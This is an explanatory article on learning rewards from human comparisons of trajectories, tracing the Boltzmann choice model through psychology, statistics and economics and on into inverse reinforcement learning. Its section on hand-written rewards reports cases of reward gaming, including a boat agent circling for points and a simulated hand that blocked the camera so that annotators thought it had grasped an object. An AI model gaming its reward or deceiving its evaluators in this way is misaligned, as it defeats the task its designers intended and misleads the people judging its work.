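# Learning rewards from pairwise comparisons of trajectories: the Boltzmann choice model and its origins in the theory of preference

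## Rewards, trajectories and noisy choices

Reward learning is a group of methods in artificial intelligence for working out what a person wants a machine to do from what that person does or chooses. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces these numbers is called the reward function. Engineers ordinarily write it themselves, but in reward learning they gather evidence from people, such as recordings of them doing the task or their judgements about which of two attempts is better, and look for a reward function that would explain that evidence.

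Explaining a choice requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which people tend to pick better options but sometimes slip, and the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), still describes this as the standard model of human decision-making. It is now used well beyond robotics. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), much of the reward learning for language models works by showing a person two candidates, asking which is better, and fitting a model whose differences in reward predict the answers.

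### Basic terms

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. A state is the situation at one moment, which for a robot means its position, the angles of its joints and its surroundings. An action is what the agent does next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by running a policy from start to finish. A segment, or clip, is an unbroken piece of a trajectory.

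The reward function assigns a number to each step, written R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the partial return is the same sum over a segment. Many researchers also apply a discount factor, so that rewards count for less the later they come. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) use the plain sum for short clips. They interpret this as assuming that the viewer does not care when in the clip the good part happens. Because the policy and the environment can both involve chance, training aims for the highest average return.

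People supply evidence about the reward in two main forms. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces to show the desired behaviour, for instance by driving a car or guiding a robot's arm. A comparison is a statement by a person, called the annotator, of which of two displayed trajectories they prefer. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows a comparison interface in which two clips, each one or two seconds long, play side by side above four buttons, for left, right, a tie and "can't tell".

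### The trouble with writing a reward by hand

The reward is easy to write for some tasks, such as chess, where a win can count as +1. It is harder to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the examples that Christiano and colleagues give. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear what function of camera images and joint angles would identify a well-scrambled egg. So designers write a simpler reward that usually correlates with what they want, and the agent optimises that instead.

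*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents earned high rewards without doing what their designers intended. The best known concerns CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers used the game's score as the reward, expecting it to reflect progress in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent still scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

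Designers sometimes have little alternative to a flawed score. In the dungeon game NetHack, the real goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Agents achieve this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Competitors in a 2021 contest therefore commonly trained agents on the game score, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold, and many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters. Robotics has the same difficulty with long tasks. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, call reward design a central bottleneck for robots that improve their own policies, since a record of success or failure at the end provides too little signal.

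In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad between two flags. The practitioners received eight ready-made features and only had to choose the weights. Five of them could see only the returns that their weights gave to pairs of example landings. These five adjusted the weights about 50 times each, and agents trained on their final rewards reached the pad in 20 percent of trials on average. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, which with five people is only possible if roughly one reward function worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did.

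The remaining six practitioners also saw a score for how closely their reward function's ranking of the landings agreed with an expert's choices. They averaged 63 percent, after 44 adjustments. Eleven people is a small sample and the averages are rough, but the score that helped was notably a summary of an expert's comparisons. People also tune rewards by trial and error outside this experiment. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process, they had written down a reward and then revised it by hand until the car's behaviour was satisfactory.

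### Recognising and demonstrating

When a reward is hard to write, the obvious alternative is to show the machine what to do. This works well when a capable person can perform the task with the machine's own body, but often nobody can. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, worked with PR2 and Baxter, two-armed robots with seven joints in each arm. To demonstrate a movement on such an arm, a person must specify the position of the whole arm at every moment, not just the path of the hand, and the positions must form a smooth motion. Jain and colleagues compare this to web search, where few users could name the best pages for a query but most can tell which of the listed results is better. People who can demonstrate are still in short supply, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) cites robots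 that are difficult to operate and tasks with few skilled experts.

The standard illustration is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. No human has the right body to demonstrate the flip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which is closer to a backflip. Christiano and colleagues used 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to train Hopper to flip repeatedly and land upright. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify" and reports a test of how hard it was to specify. The researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward themselves. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height, joint effort and backward sliding. It produced a flip, but they judged it much less elegant than the one trained from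 comparisons, which had taken less than half the human time. The researchers also answered the 900 questions, so the result is not evidence about untrained annotators, and they judged the elegance of both flips themselves.

A less obvious reason to distrust demonstrations is that people may not want what they demonstrate. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator and later brought them back as passengers. Each rode in simulated cars with four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. The students tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own, and to believe that the style they preferred was theirs. The study tested only 15 young drivers, in front of a projector screen, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But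 if the effect holds at all, a car that copied its owner perfectly would drive less defensively than the owner would like, and only asking what the owner prefers would reveal this.

Annotators can recognize only what is visible in the clip. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues also recount, annotators watched a simulated hand from a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

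### The Boltzmann formula

To turn any of this evidence into a reward function, the learner needs to know how probable each choice would have been if a given reward function were the true one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the assumption in a form that covers any set of options. When the options are trajectories, it is:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

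Here C is the choice set, all the options the person is assumed to have chosen from, and c is the option they picked. The reward function r gives option c the value r(c), which for a trajectory is its return. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The denominator, called the partition function, sums over every option c′ in C, including c, so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option.

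When two options differ in value by one unit, the odds of choosing the higher-valued one over the other are exp(β), because dividing one probability by the other cancels their shared denominator.

- At β = 0 the odds are even. The same holds for any difference in value, so the person is choosing at random.
- At β = 1 the better option is about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. If the gap widens to three units, the ratio rises to about 20.
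- At β = 10 a gap of one unit already gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. As β grows without limit, the best option in the set takes all the probability.

For any β above zero, the model predicts frequent mistakes when two options are nearly tied and few when one is plainly better. This is a substantive and restrictive claim about people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noise of this kind cannot account for all the ways humans fail to act optimally.

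Papers often omit β. Kaufmann and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues both give the formula for two options without it, which amounts to setting β = 1. Halving β and doubling every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so if the reward has no fixed scale, the choice of β only sets its units. The value does matter once the scale is fixed, or when some of the evidence is more reliable than the rest. Setting β too high is worse than setting it too low, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). When β is too high, the model gives mistakes almost no probability, so the learner fits the reward function to accidental choices as if they were deliberate.

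The formula gives the probability of a choice under a known reward function, but the learner observes the choice and has to infer the reward function. Jeon and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a prior probability for each. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Candidates that made the choice relatively likely gain probability, and the others lose it. When β is very large, the rule effectively eliminates any candidate that values another option in C above the chosen one. In both cases, the learner's conclusion depends on which options it includes in C.

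### A robot, a rug and three paths

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their account with a small grid on which a robot has to get past a rug, and a simplified version is enough to make the arithmetic concrete. The robot must cross a room. Reaching the goal earns 3, each rug cell it drives over costs 1, and each detour step costs 1. Three of its possible paths are these:

| Path | Route to the goal | Return |
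|---|---|---|
| A | One detour step, no rug | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| B | Two rug cells, no detour | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| C | Three detour steps, no rug | 3 − 3 = 0 |

The robot's owner cares about the rug and the detours in exactly these proportions, but the robot starts without any of the numbers. Suppose the owner steers it along path A. The learner treats this demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories the owner could have produced, including B, C and many paths that wander about and never reach the goal. Nobody listed these options, so the choice set is implicit. According to Jeon and colleagues, the learner benefits from the owner's search through far more options than any screen could display, but it has to rely on an assumption about what those options were, and a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward.

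Now suppose that the owner never touches the controls. A screen shows paths A and B, and the owner picks A, the same path as before. The reward function, β and the numerator of the formula stay the same. Only the denominator changes: it now sums over two paths instead of every path the robot could take, because the learner assumes the person is choosing only between A and B.

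## The choice formula in psychology, statistics and economics

If paths A and B have returns of 2 and 1 and β is 1, the formula gives the owner a probability of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 0.731, of picking A. This formula is much older than reward learning. Psychologists arrived at it by studying how people judge things like weights and handwriting, and mathematicians and statisticians arrived at it by working out how to rate competitors who have met in pairs. Economists later used it to predict choices such as how people travel. The name "Boltzmann" comes from physics, where the same expression gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy.

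### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

Thurstone (1927), a psychologist at the University of Chicago, began *A Law of Comparative Judgment* with the fact that people who compare the same two items several times, such as two samples of handwriting, do not always prefer the same one. He concluded that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The most common value is the sample's position on a psychological scale. The closer two samples are on this scale, the more often the person's preference between them will reverse.

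If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the distance between two samples can be worked out from how often people prefer one to the other:

S₁ − S₂ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the samples, and x is the proportion of judgements in favour of sample 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely the impression of each sample fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. This correlation can be positive if a judge in a generous mood overrates both samples, or negative if a very fine sample makes its neighbour look worse.

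This equation has too many unknowns to be usable if every pair has its own correlation. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. With one correlation for the whole series, an experimenter needs at least five samples, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. Case V, the simplest, assumes no correlation and the same fluctuation for every sample. If that fluctuation is the unit of measurement, the equation becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.414x. When 76 percent of judgements favour sample 1, x is 0.707 and the samples lie one unit apart.

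Thurstone recommended Case V, which drops the correlation between the two impressions, only for "rather coarse scaling". But Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that a correlation common to all pairs changes the units of the scale but none of the predictions. For example, a judge's generous mood raises both impressions by the same amount, so it cancels when the judge compares them.

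Thurstone chose the normal curve provisionally. He defined the scale by spacing the samples so that impressions of any one of them would be normally distributed. That definition could fail, because the same spacing also has to make impressions of the neighbouring samples normal. Thurstone suggested that researchers test whether triangular or other distributions fitted the data better.

### Strengths estimated from contests

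In 1929 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, better known for set theory, proposed a way to rate tournament players who have met different opponents different numbers of times. Counting wins in such cases is unfair to players with hard schedules. Zermelo instead gave each player i a positive strength vᵢ, such that i beats j with probability vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ). A player of strength 6 would beat a player of strength 2 with probability 3/4. The model does not involve impressions or utilities.

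Zermelo chose the strengths that make the observed results most probable, a method now known as maximum likelihood. Suppose Ann has beaten Bob in three of four games, and Bob has beaten Cal in two of three. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 reproduce both records exactly. They also imply that Ann, who has never played Cal, would win six games in seven against him.

If Ann and Cal play seven games and Ann wins only four, no strengths can reproduce all three records. The best compromise is about 1.77 for Ann, 1.03 for Bob and 1 for Cal. With these strengths, Ann beats Bob 63 percent of the time and Cal 64 percent of the time, and Bob beats Cal 51 percent of the time. Each player's expected number of wins then equals the actual number. For Ann, this is 4 × 0.63 + 7 × 0.64 = 7. Zermelo also gave a procedure for finding such strengths by updating them repeatedly. It fails if a player has never lost, because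 no finite strength is then high enough.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the same model in 1952 for experiments in which each block of comparisons covers only some of the items, and it is now named after them. Elo chess ratings also use it. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of utility at β = 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

### Luce's axiom

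In *Individual Choice Behavior*, a book of 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula for any number of options from one assumption about observable choices. Take a large set of options C and a smaller set S inside it. Luce's choice axiom is:

P_S(i) = P_C(i) / Σ P_C(j), summing over every j in S

If someone removes options from the menu, the probabilities of the remaining options all grow by the same factor. Suppose a person offered all three paths across the room picks A with probability 0.665, B with 0.245 and C with 0.090. Without C, the probability of A must be 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245), which is 0.731.

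The derivation is short. It assumes that every option has some chance of being picked, so none of the probabilities is zero.

1. Write the axiom for two options i and j in S and divide one equation by the other. The sums cancel, leaving P_S(i) / P_S(j) = P_C(i) / P_C(j). The odds between i and j are therefore the same on every menu.
2. Give each option a strength vᵢ equal to P_C(i), or to any fixed multiple of it. The axiom becomes P_S(i) = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ, which is Luce's ratio rule. With two options it is the Bradley–Terry model.
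3. Every strength is positive, so it has a logarithm. Call this logarithm βuᵢ, which makes vᵢ = exp(βuᵢ). Substituting gives exp(βuᵢ) / Σ exp(βuⱼ), the Boltzmann formula.

The third step only changes the notation, because any set of positive numbers can be written as exponentials. The exponential becomes a claim about people only when u has a meaning of its own, as it does in reward learning, where u is the return of a trajectory. Luce's axiom does not require a path's strength to be the exponential of its return. If all the returns are positive, a model in which strength equals return would also satisfy the axiom, and it would give A a probability of 2/3 against B.

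There are still reasons to prefer the exponential. Suppose that reaching the goal earned 10 instead of 3 on every path. The returns of A and B would rise to 9 and 8, and A's probability would fall from 0.667 to 0.529 in the model with strengths equal to returns, although the difference between the two returns is unchanged. Under the exponential, it stays at 0.731. The exponential also works with negative returns. But these arguments concern convenience and plausibility, and they don't establish whether people's log-odds grow in proportion to return.

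### Why log-odds must add up

The ratio rule makes a strong prediction about pairs. The odds of A over B are v_A / v_B, and the odds of B over C are v_B / v_C. Multiplying them gives v_A / v_C, the odds of A over C. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

At β = 1, A beats B with probability 0.731, and B beats C with the same probability. These are odds of 2.718 to 1, so the odds of A over C must be 2.718 × 2.718, or 7.389 to 1, which is a probability of 0.881.

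This holds for any choice of utilities. If people preferred A to C 80 percent of the time, or 95 percent, their choices would still rank the trajectories in a sensible order, but they would contradict the model. Twenty trajectories make 190 pairs, and the model has to fit all 190 probabilities with 19 numbers, because only differences in utility matter. This restriction also reduces the number of comparisons needed, since a learner can predict the answer for a pair that nobody has judged. Whether people's comparisons of trajectories satisfy the restriction is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

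Other models connect the three probabilities differently. In Thurstone's Case V, distances on the normal curve, rather than log-odds, add up, and A beats C with probability 0.891. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a third model in 1969, in which each option has a threshold and the animal's level of excitation fluctuates. If the level passes only one threshold, the animal picks that option. If it passes both, the animal picks at random, and if it passes neither, the process starts again. In this model, A beats C with probability 0.855.

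These differences are small. A table in Luce's book shows that the axiom and Case V make almost identical predictions for pairs, and Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's paired-comparison data very well. Even an experimenter who knew the other two probabilities exactly would need about 4,000 judgements of A against C to tell 0.881 from 0.891 with reasonable confidence. A good fit to paired comparisons is therefore weak evidence for the logistic curve in particular.

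### From random utility to the logit

Economists developed the random utility model from Thurstone's account, which, unlike Luce's axiom, explains why the same person might choose differently on different occasions. In *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, Block and Marschak (1959) treated choice as the result of a ranking that varies at random, with the person picking the highest-ranked option available. This history crosses disciplines. Jacob Marschak was an economist and the paper first appeared in an economics series, but its final version came out in 1960 in a volume on probability and statistics.

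If we assume only that choices come from random rankings, and A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731 each, the probability that A beats C can be anything from 0.46 to 1. The lower limit holds because at least 46 percent of the rankings must place A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Narrowing this range to the single figure of 0.881 requires assuming a particular kind of noise.

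The noise that produces the Boltzmann formula follows the Gumbel distribution, which Yellott calls the double exponential. The probability that a Gumbel term X is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)), and the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. Holman and Marley discovered the connection between this distribution and the formula, and Luce and Patrick Suppes reported it in 1965. In the proof Yellott gives, each option i has utility uᵢ + Xᵢ, where the Xᵢ are independent Gumbel terms, and the person picks the option with the highest utility.

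1. Write vᵢ for exp(uᵢ), and write Xᵢ as −ln Yᵢ. Yᵢ then follows the exponential distribution, the usual model for the waiting time until a random event.
2. The utility uᵢ + Xᵢ equals ln(vᵢ / Yᵢ). It is highest for the option with the smallest value of Yᵢ / vᵢ.
3. Yᵢ / vᵢ is also a waiting time, for an event that occurs at the rate vᵢ. The choice is thus equivalent to a race between alarm clocks that go off at random, in which the person takes the option whose clock rings first.
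4. The probability that clock i is still silent at time y is exp(−vᵢy). For i to win at time y, it must ring then and all the others must still be silent. Adding this up over all times gives ∫ vᵢ exp(−y Σ vⱼ) dy, which equals vᵢ / Σ vⱼ.

The last expression is Luce's ratio rule, with strengths exp(uᵢ). For two options it equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂))). Option 1 is chosen when X₂ − X₁ is smaller than u₁ − u₂, so this formula, as a function of u₁ − u₂, is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between two Gumbel terms. That distribution is the logistic, and the choice model based on it is the logit. If the noise is Xᵢ / β instead of Xᵢ, the same steps give strengths exp(βuᵢ), so doubling β is equivalent to halving the noise.

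The economist Daniel McFadden turned the formula into a method for predicting choices that nobody has yet made. McFadden (1972) named the method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that appeared in a book in 1974. Zermelo's players and Thurstone's handwriting samples each had their own number, so a new player or sample had no number until somebody compared it with the others. In the conditional logit, utility is a weighted sum of an option's attributes, so an analyst who has estimated the weights can calculate the utility of a new option from its attributes.

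Suppose that commuters' choices imply a weight of −0.05 for each minute of travel and −0.4 for each dollar. A bus that takes 40 minutes and costs $2 has a utility of −2.8, and a car journey that takes 25 minutes and costs $6 has a utility of −3.65. The difference of 0.85 implies a 70 percent probability that a commuter takes the bus. A planner can calculate, before buying a faster bus, that cutting the trip to 30 minutes would raise this probability to 79 percent. NobelPrize.org's page *Daniel L. McFadden* mentions the prediction of public transport use as one of the method's achievements. Reward learning likewise needs a rule that can score any trajectory from its contents, because an agent seldom produces exactly the same trajectory twice.

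### Whether other noise would fit

Gumbel noise is sufficient for the Boltzmann formula, and Yellott investigated whether it is also necessary. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had shown in 1957 that, for pairs, a model with independent noise agrees with Luce's axiom only if the difference between two noise terms is logistic. The remaining question was whether the terms themselves then have to be Gumbel.

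The choice formula for pairs does not require Gumbel noise. The simplest counterexample is the mirror image of Gumbel noise, which has its longer tail on the low side. The difference between two noise terms has the same distribution in both cases, so every prediction about pairs is the same. In 1964 the statistician R. G. Laha constructed a distribution that is neither Gumbel nor its mirror image but still has logistic differences. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

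Three options are enough to tell the candidates apart. With all three paths on the screen and β = 1, the two versions of Gumbel noise give these probabilities:

| Noise | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Gumbel, mirrored | 0.702 | 0.245 | 0.053 |

With mirrored noise, A is 2.87 times as likely as B when C is available but 2.72 times as likely when it is not, so Luce's axiom fails. Yellott proved that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom for choices from both pairs and triples. Yellott and McFadden had each proved weaker versions earlier, which needed choice sets of every size and additional technical assumptions.

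A researcher therefore cannot establish from pairwise comparisons that the noise is Gumbel, however many they collect. This matters only when someone fits a model to pairs and then uses it for larger choice sets, such as all the trajectories a person could have demonstrated, because models that agree on every pair can disagree on larger sets. Thurstone's normal noise doesn't have this ambiguity, because a theorem Harald Cramér proved in 1936 implies that if the differences are normal, the noise terms must be normal too.

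Because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, a person who picks the option with the lowest noisy utility does not follow the ratio rule in reverse, with strengths of exp(−u). Path C has a probability of 0.702 of being named the worst under Gumbel noise, while the reversed rule gives 0.665. Luce proved in 1959 that no model of this type can satisfy the axiom for both best and worst choices unless all the options are equally good. The problem does not arise with two options, because naming the worse one amounts to choosing the better one.

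Yellott also looked for a reason to assume Gumbel noise. Suppose a person may take one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the person is instead offered ten identical servings of each, and may still take only one, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott proved that, if each serving has its own independent noise term, this holds for every number of servings only when the noise is Gumbel. The largest of k Gumbel terms has the same distribution as a single term shifted up by ln k, so offering k servings of each drink shifts all three by the same amount and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

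The argument is attractive because this condition is weaker than Luce's axiom, but it strangely assumes that a person forms ten unrelated impressions of ten identical cups. This assumption causes problems when some drinks are copied more than others. If the three drinks are equally attractive and only the coffee is doubled, the model raises the probability of choosing coffee from a third to a half. This is the source of the well-known red bus/blue bus objection.

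### Logit and probit on a common scale

The probit is the choice model with normally distributed noise, so Thurstone's Case V is a probit. Comparing it with the logit requires some care, because a utility difference of 1 means nothing until one knows how large the noise is. A standard Gumbel term has a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64, and the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1.81. Writers on the probit fix the noise in different ways, with different results:

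| Model | Standard deviation of the noise difference | Probability of the better option at a utility difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, standard Gumbel noise | 1.81 | 0.731 |
| Probit, same variance as the logit | 1.81 | 0.709 |
| Probit, each noise term with variance 1 (Thurstone's unit) | 1.41 | 0.760 |
| Probit, noise difference with variance 1 | 1.00 | 0.841 |

Most of the variation in the last column comes from the units. With equal variances the two models differ by only 0.022, and fitting the probit's scale to the data would bring them even closer.

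The logit and the probit differ sharply when one option is much worse than the other. At a utility difference of 10, the logit gives the worse option a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the probit with the same variance gives it about 1 in 57 million. As the gap widens, the logarithm of this probability falls in proportion to the gap under the logit and to its square under the probit. A careless click on an obviously worse trajectory therefore distorts the estimated reward more if the noise is assumed to be normal, as it also does if β is set too high. The logit is also easier to compute when there are more than two options.

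### Two readings of the randomness

In Thurstone's account of a single observer, the randomness is in the chooser, who gets different impressions of the same two samples on different days. If one sample is in fact better, some of the chooser's answers are mistakes.

Economists usually attribute the randomness to the analyst's incomplete knowledge. In Access Magazine in 2002, McFadden explained choice probabilities by "a distribution of tastes" in the population, and credited "work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak, and Luce". As the cost of an option rises, people with different tastes switch to another at different points. A commuter may take the slower bus every day for a good reason that the survey did not record, such as a guaranteed seat. The analyst sees only some of the reasons for people's choices and treats the rest as noise, so on this reading the noise does not represent mistakes.

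Thurstone had used both. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Case V describes a group of observers who each judge a pair only once, so the noise also includes differences between people. Thurstone had warned in the 1927 paper that moving from one observer to a group was less certain for handwriting than for weights. He thought it safe to assume a normal distribution unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

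Suppose, as a simple case of such a split, that 73.1 percent of annotators always rank the three paths A, B, C and the others always rank them C, B, A. In the pooled answers, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731 each, as before. But A also beats C with probability 0.731, whereas the Boltzmann formula requires 0.881. Asking the same people the same question twice would distinguish fixed tastes from random slips, since annotators with fixed tastes would repeat their answers and annotators who slip at random often would not. One answer per person about a single pair is not enough to distinguish them.

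Reward learning researchers mostly interpret the randomness in choices as error by the chooser. They call β a rationality coefficient, describe the choice of a lower-return trajectory as a mistake, and train the agent to maximise the reward without the noise. The main evidence for this interpretation is their vocabulary, because papers tend to state the formula without discussing where the randomness comes from. The interpretation often fits the data badly, since many datasets pool the answers of different annotators.

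Some recent work moves towards the economists' position. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from random utility theory and treats the quality of a language model's response as a random quantity. The Bradley–Terry model, with its Gumbel noise, is a special case of this approach. The method learns a distribution of ratings for each response. The distribution can have two peaks, one for annotators who like the response and another for those who do not. The method's accuracy on tests of reward models is 2.9 to 7.4 percent higher than that of earlier methods. The new models also differ from the old in several other ways, so the gain may not come from the treatment of noise.

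One can also use the formula without believing either account. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes the usual way of fitting a Bradley–Terry reward as binary classification, predicting which response the annotator chose. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, noted that analysts could use, or misuse, the logit this way with no theory of choice behind it. That is reasonable if the only aim is to predict more answers of the same kind. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economists*, contrasts economists, who try to recover people's preferences from data, with reinforcement learning researchers, who typically take the objective as given and look for a policy that achieves it. Reward learning estimates an objective and then has an agent pursue it, so it matters what the estimate leaves out.

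Suppose the owner picks path A over path B 73 percent of the time. If the other 27 percent of choices are mistakes, the robot should always take path A. But if the owner chose path B because they were in a hurry, or knew the rug was due for cleaning anyway, then path B was the right choice on those occasions. A robot that always took path A would be wrong on 27 percent of its trips, and more comparisons of the same two paths would not help unless the robot could also observe what had changed.

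## Demonstrations as a choice among all possible trajectories

When the owner steers the robot along path A, the learner sees one trajectory and has to work out which reward function would make a person produce it. Researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and learns behaviour from it.

### Many rewards fit one demonstration

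Suppose the learner doesn't know what a rug cell or a detour step costs. Path A, with one detour step, beats path B, with two rug cells, if a detour step costs less than two rug cells. It beats path C if a detour step costs more than zero. Both conditions hold if a rug cell and a detour step each cost 1, and also if a rug cell costs 5 and a detour step costs 1. But in another room, where the robot must either cross one rug cell or take three detour steps, it would cross the rug under the first pair of costs and take the detour under the second.

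A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every trajectory optimal (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Ng and Russell (2000) therefore began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Some differences within this set are harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes the best policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many other differences do change it, though perhaps only in situations the demonstrator never met, like the second room.

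Imperfect demonstrations bring the opposite problem, because there may be no sensible reward under which they are optimal, as when a driver takes a wrong turn and doubles back. A model of noisy choice deals with both problems by giving each trajectory a probability under a given reward, instead of only permitting or excluding it. There are two ways to apply the Boltzmann formula here, and they give different answers.

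### Choosing one action at a time

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the formula to each action separately:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q\*(s, a′))

Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The sum covers only the actions available in that state, so it has four terms for a robot that can move in four directions. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout, which lets the learner multiply the probabilities of the separate actions and apply Bayes' rule.

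The result is a probability for every candidate reward, which preserves the ambiguity among them. The designer can use the prior to encode existing knowledge, for example that most states have a reward near zero. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to choosing the most probable reward under one such prior, provided that the expert's policy is optimal and completely known. They also prove that a robot that must choose one policy should optimise the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

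Computing Q\* takes the most work, because it depends on the reward and the learner has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the work by moving through the candidates in small steps and adjusting the previous optimal policy each time. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered the true rewards more closely than Ng and Russell's. Fifteen years later, Gleave and Toyer still described the Bayesian approach as difficult to scale beyond relatively simple environments.

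### Choosing a whole trajectory

Ziebart and colleagues instead treat the demonstration as a single choice from all possible trajectories. They describe each trajectory ξ by a list of counts f(ξ), such as the number of rug cells and detour steps, and assume that its return is a weighted sum of these counts:

P(ξ) = exp(θ · f(ξ)) / Z(θ)

The learner estimates the weights θ, and the partition function Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over every trajectory. There is no separate β because the weights absorb it. The learner adjusts the weights until the average counts under the model equal the average counts in the demonstrations. An agent that matches these counts also matches the demonstrator's average return, whatever the demonstrator's true weights are, because the return is a weighted sum of the counts.

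Ziebart and colleagues show the difference between the two models with three equally good routes between two places. Routes 1 and 2 begin along the same road and split later, while route 3 is separate from the start. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action model, the traveller first picks between two roads, so route 3 gets one half and the others get a quarter each. The action model's probabilities change on the way back because the traveller reaches the junctions in a different order.

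The action model can even give the worst route the highest probability. If routes 1 and 2 each have a return 0.2 higher than route 3's and β is 1, it gives routes 1 and 2 a probability of 0.275 each and route 3 0.45. The trajectory model gives them 0.355, 0.355 and 0.290, so the routes with higher returns are more probable.

To test the models on real choices, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The trajectory model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3 percent for the action model and 72.4 percent for a model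 that picked the fastest route. The improvement over the action model is small, though with so many trips it is statistically significant. The two models differed more in the probabilities they assigned to the drivers' actual routes, which were on average almost three times as high under the trajectory model.

### When luck looks like choice

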